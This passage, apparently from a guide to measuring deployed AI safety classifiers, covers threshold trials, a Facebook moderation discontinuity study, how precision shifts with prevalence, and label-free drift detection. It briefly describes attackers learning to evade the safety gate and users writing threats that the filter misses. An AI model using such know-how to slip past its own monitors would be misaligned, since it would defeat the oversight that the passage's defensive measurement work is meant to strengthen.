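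In the running example, the band could be the 8,092 conversations between the stricter threshold and the current one, of which 100 are harmful. With the 35% repair rate assumed earlier for these cases, withholding the fix from half of the band would cause about 18 more harmful outcomes and avoid about 200 spoiled answers. Withholding it from half of all flagged conversations would cause 315 more harmful outcomes. The smaller trial would show whether the current threshold is too low, but its 35% repair rate would be a poor estimate of the overall rate of 70%.

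*Optimizing the tie-breaker regression discontinuity design* (2018) fits one line relating score to outcome for treated subjects and another for untreated ones. It uses the gap between the lines to estimate the scores at which treatment is worthwhile. Outside the band of scores where treatment is randomized, that estimate depends on the relationship between score and outcome staying linear.

If no randomization is acceptable, a team can compare cases just above and just below the threshold. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues did this with 412 million Facebook comments from the summer of 2022. Facebook hid comments that scored above one threshold for violence and incitement, and above a higher one deleted them and warned the author. Comments on either side of a threshold are nearly alike, so a sudden difference in what happens next is probably due to the treatment. User reports and other systems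 also affected which comments Facebook deleted, so the calculation adjusts for this:

effect = jump in outcome / jump in chance of treatment

If crossing the threshold raised the chance of deletion from 20% to 70% and reduced later violations by 0.05 per user, each deletion would prevent 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1 violations.

In the week after a deletion, first-time offenders had about 0.12 fewer comments hidden or deleted, a large effect given that users just below the threshold averaged 0.23. In threads with up to 20 earlier comments, a deletion also reduced violations by other people. Hiding a comment had no detectable effect on later behavior.

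These results apply only at the two thresholds, as Horta Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge. At the upper threshold, the study compared deleting a comment with hiding it rather than with leaving it alone. The study also measured later violations by counting Facebook's own interventions, so a user who learned to write threats that the system missed would appear to have stopped breaking the rules.

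### Drift and what to track

Prevalence can drift after launch. The table shows what would happen in a million conversations if the running example's other rates stayed the same.

| Prevalence | Flag rate | Precision | Harmful outcomes prevented | Answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | 1.18% | 15.3% | 1,260 | 499 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.09% | 8.3% | 630 | 500 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 1.04% | 4.3% | 315 | 500 |
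| 1 in 4,000 | 1.02% | 2.2% | 158 | 500 |

Precision falls by a factor of seven from the first row to the last, while the flag rate hardly changes. The flag rate is easy to monitor because it needs no labels, but small changes in benign traffic can affect it more than large changes in harm. With the earlier error rates for benign prompts, an increase from 4% to 5% in the share that look alarming would raise the flag rate to 1.28%, which is more than it would rise if harmful traffic doubled.

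Tracking precision requires labeling a regular sample of flagged conversations, and even then a change can be hard to interpret. Suppose precision falls from 8.3% to 4.3% while the fix still repairs 70% of the harmful conversations it receives. Harm may have halved, leaving 185 harmful conversations per million after the fix. Or attackers may have learned to evade the gate, so that it catches 45% of harmful conversations instead of 90%, leaving 685 per million. The gate would flag the same 450 harmful conversations per million in both cases, so the team would have to audit unflagged traffic to find out whether the gate needs retraining.

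Because audits are expensive, some researchers look for warning signs that need no labels. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) recommends running a second classifier that attackers haven't optimized against. The team measures how often the two classifiers disagree on benign traffic and investigates when disagreement stays above that level. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) instead estimates how likely a safety classifier's verdicts are to be correct and uses those estimates to detect drift. A team can use these signals to decide when to label more conversations, but an unusual week of harmless traffic could also trigger them.

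The same paper notes that a classifier's implicit policy is fixed during training and may diverge from the policy of the company using it. If the company revises its rules, some cases change from benign to harmful, and the gate's measured error rates change as a result. A team that tracks precision over several months should therefore keep the old conversations and relabel a sample under the new rules before attributing a change in precision to the gate or its users.
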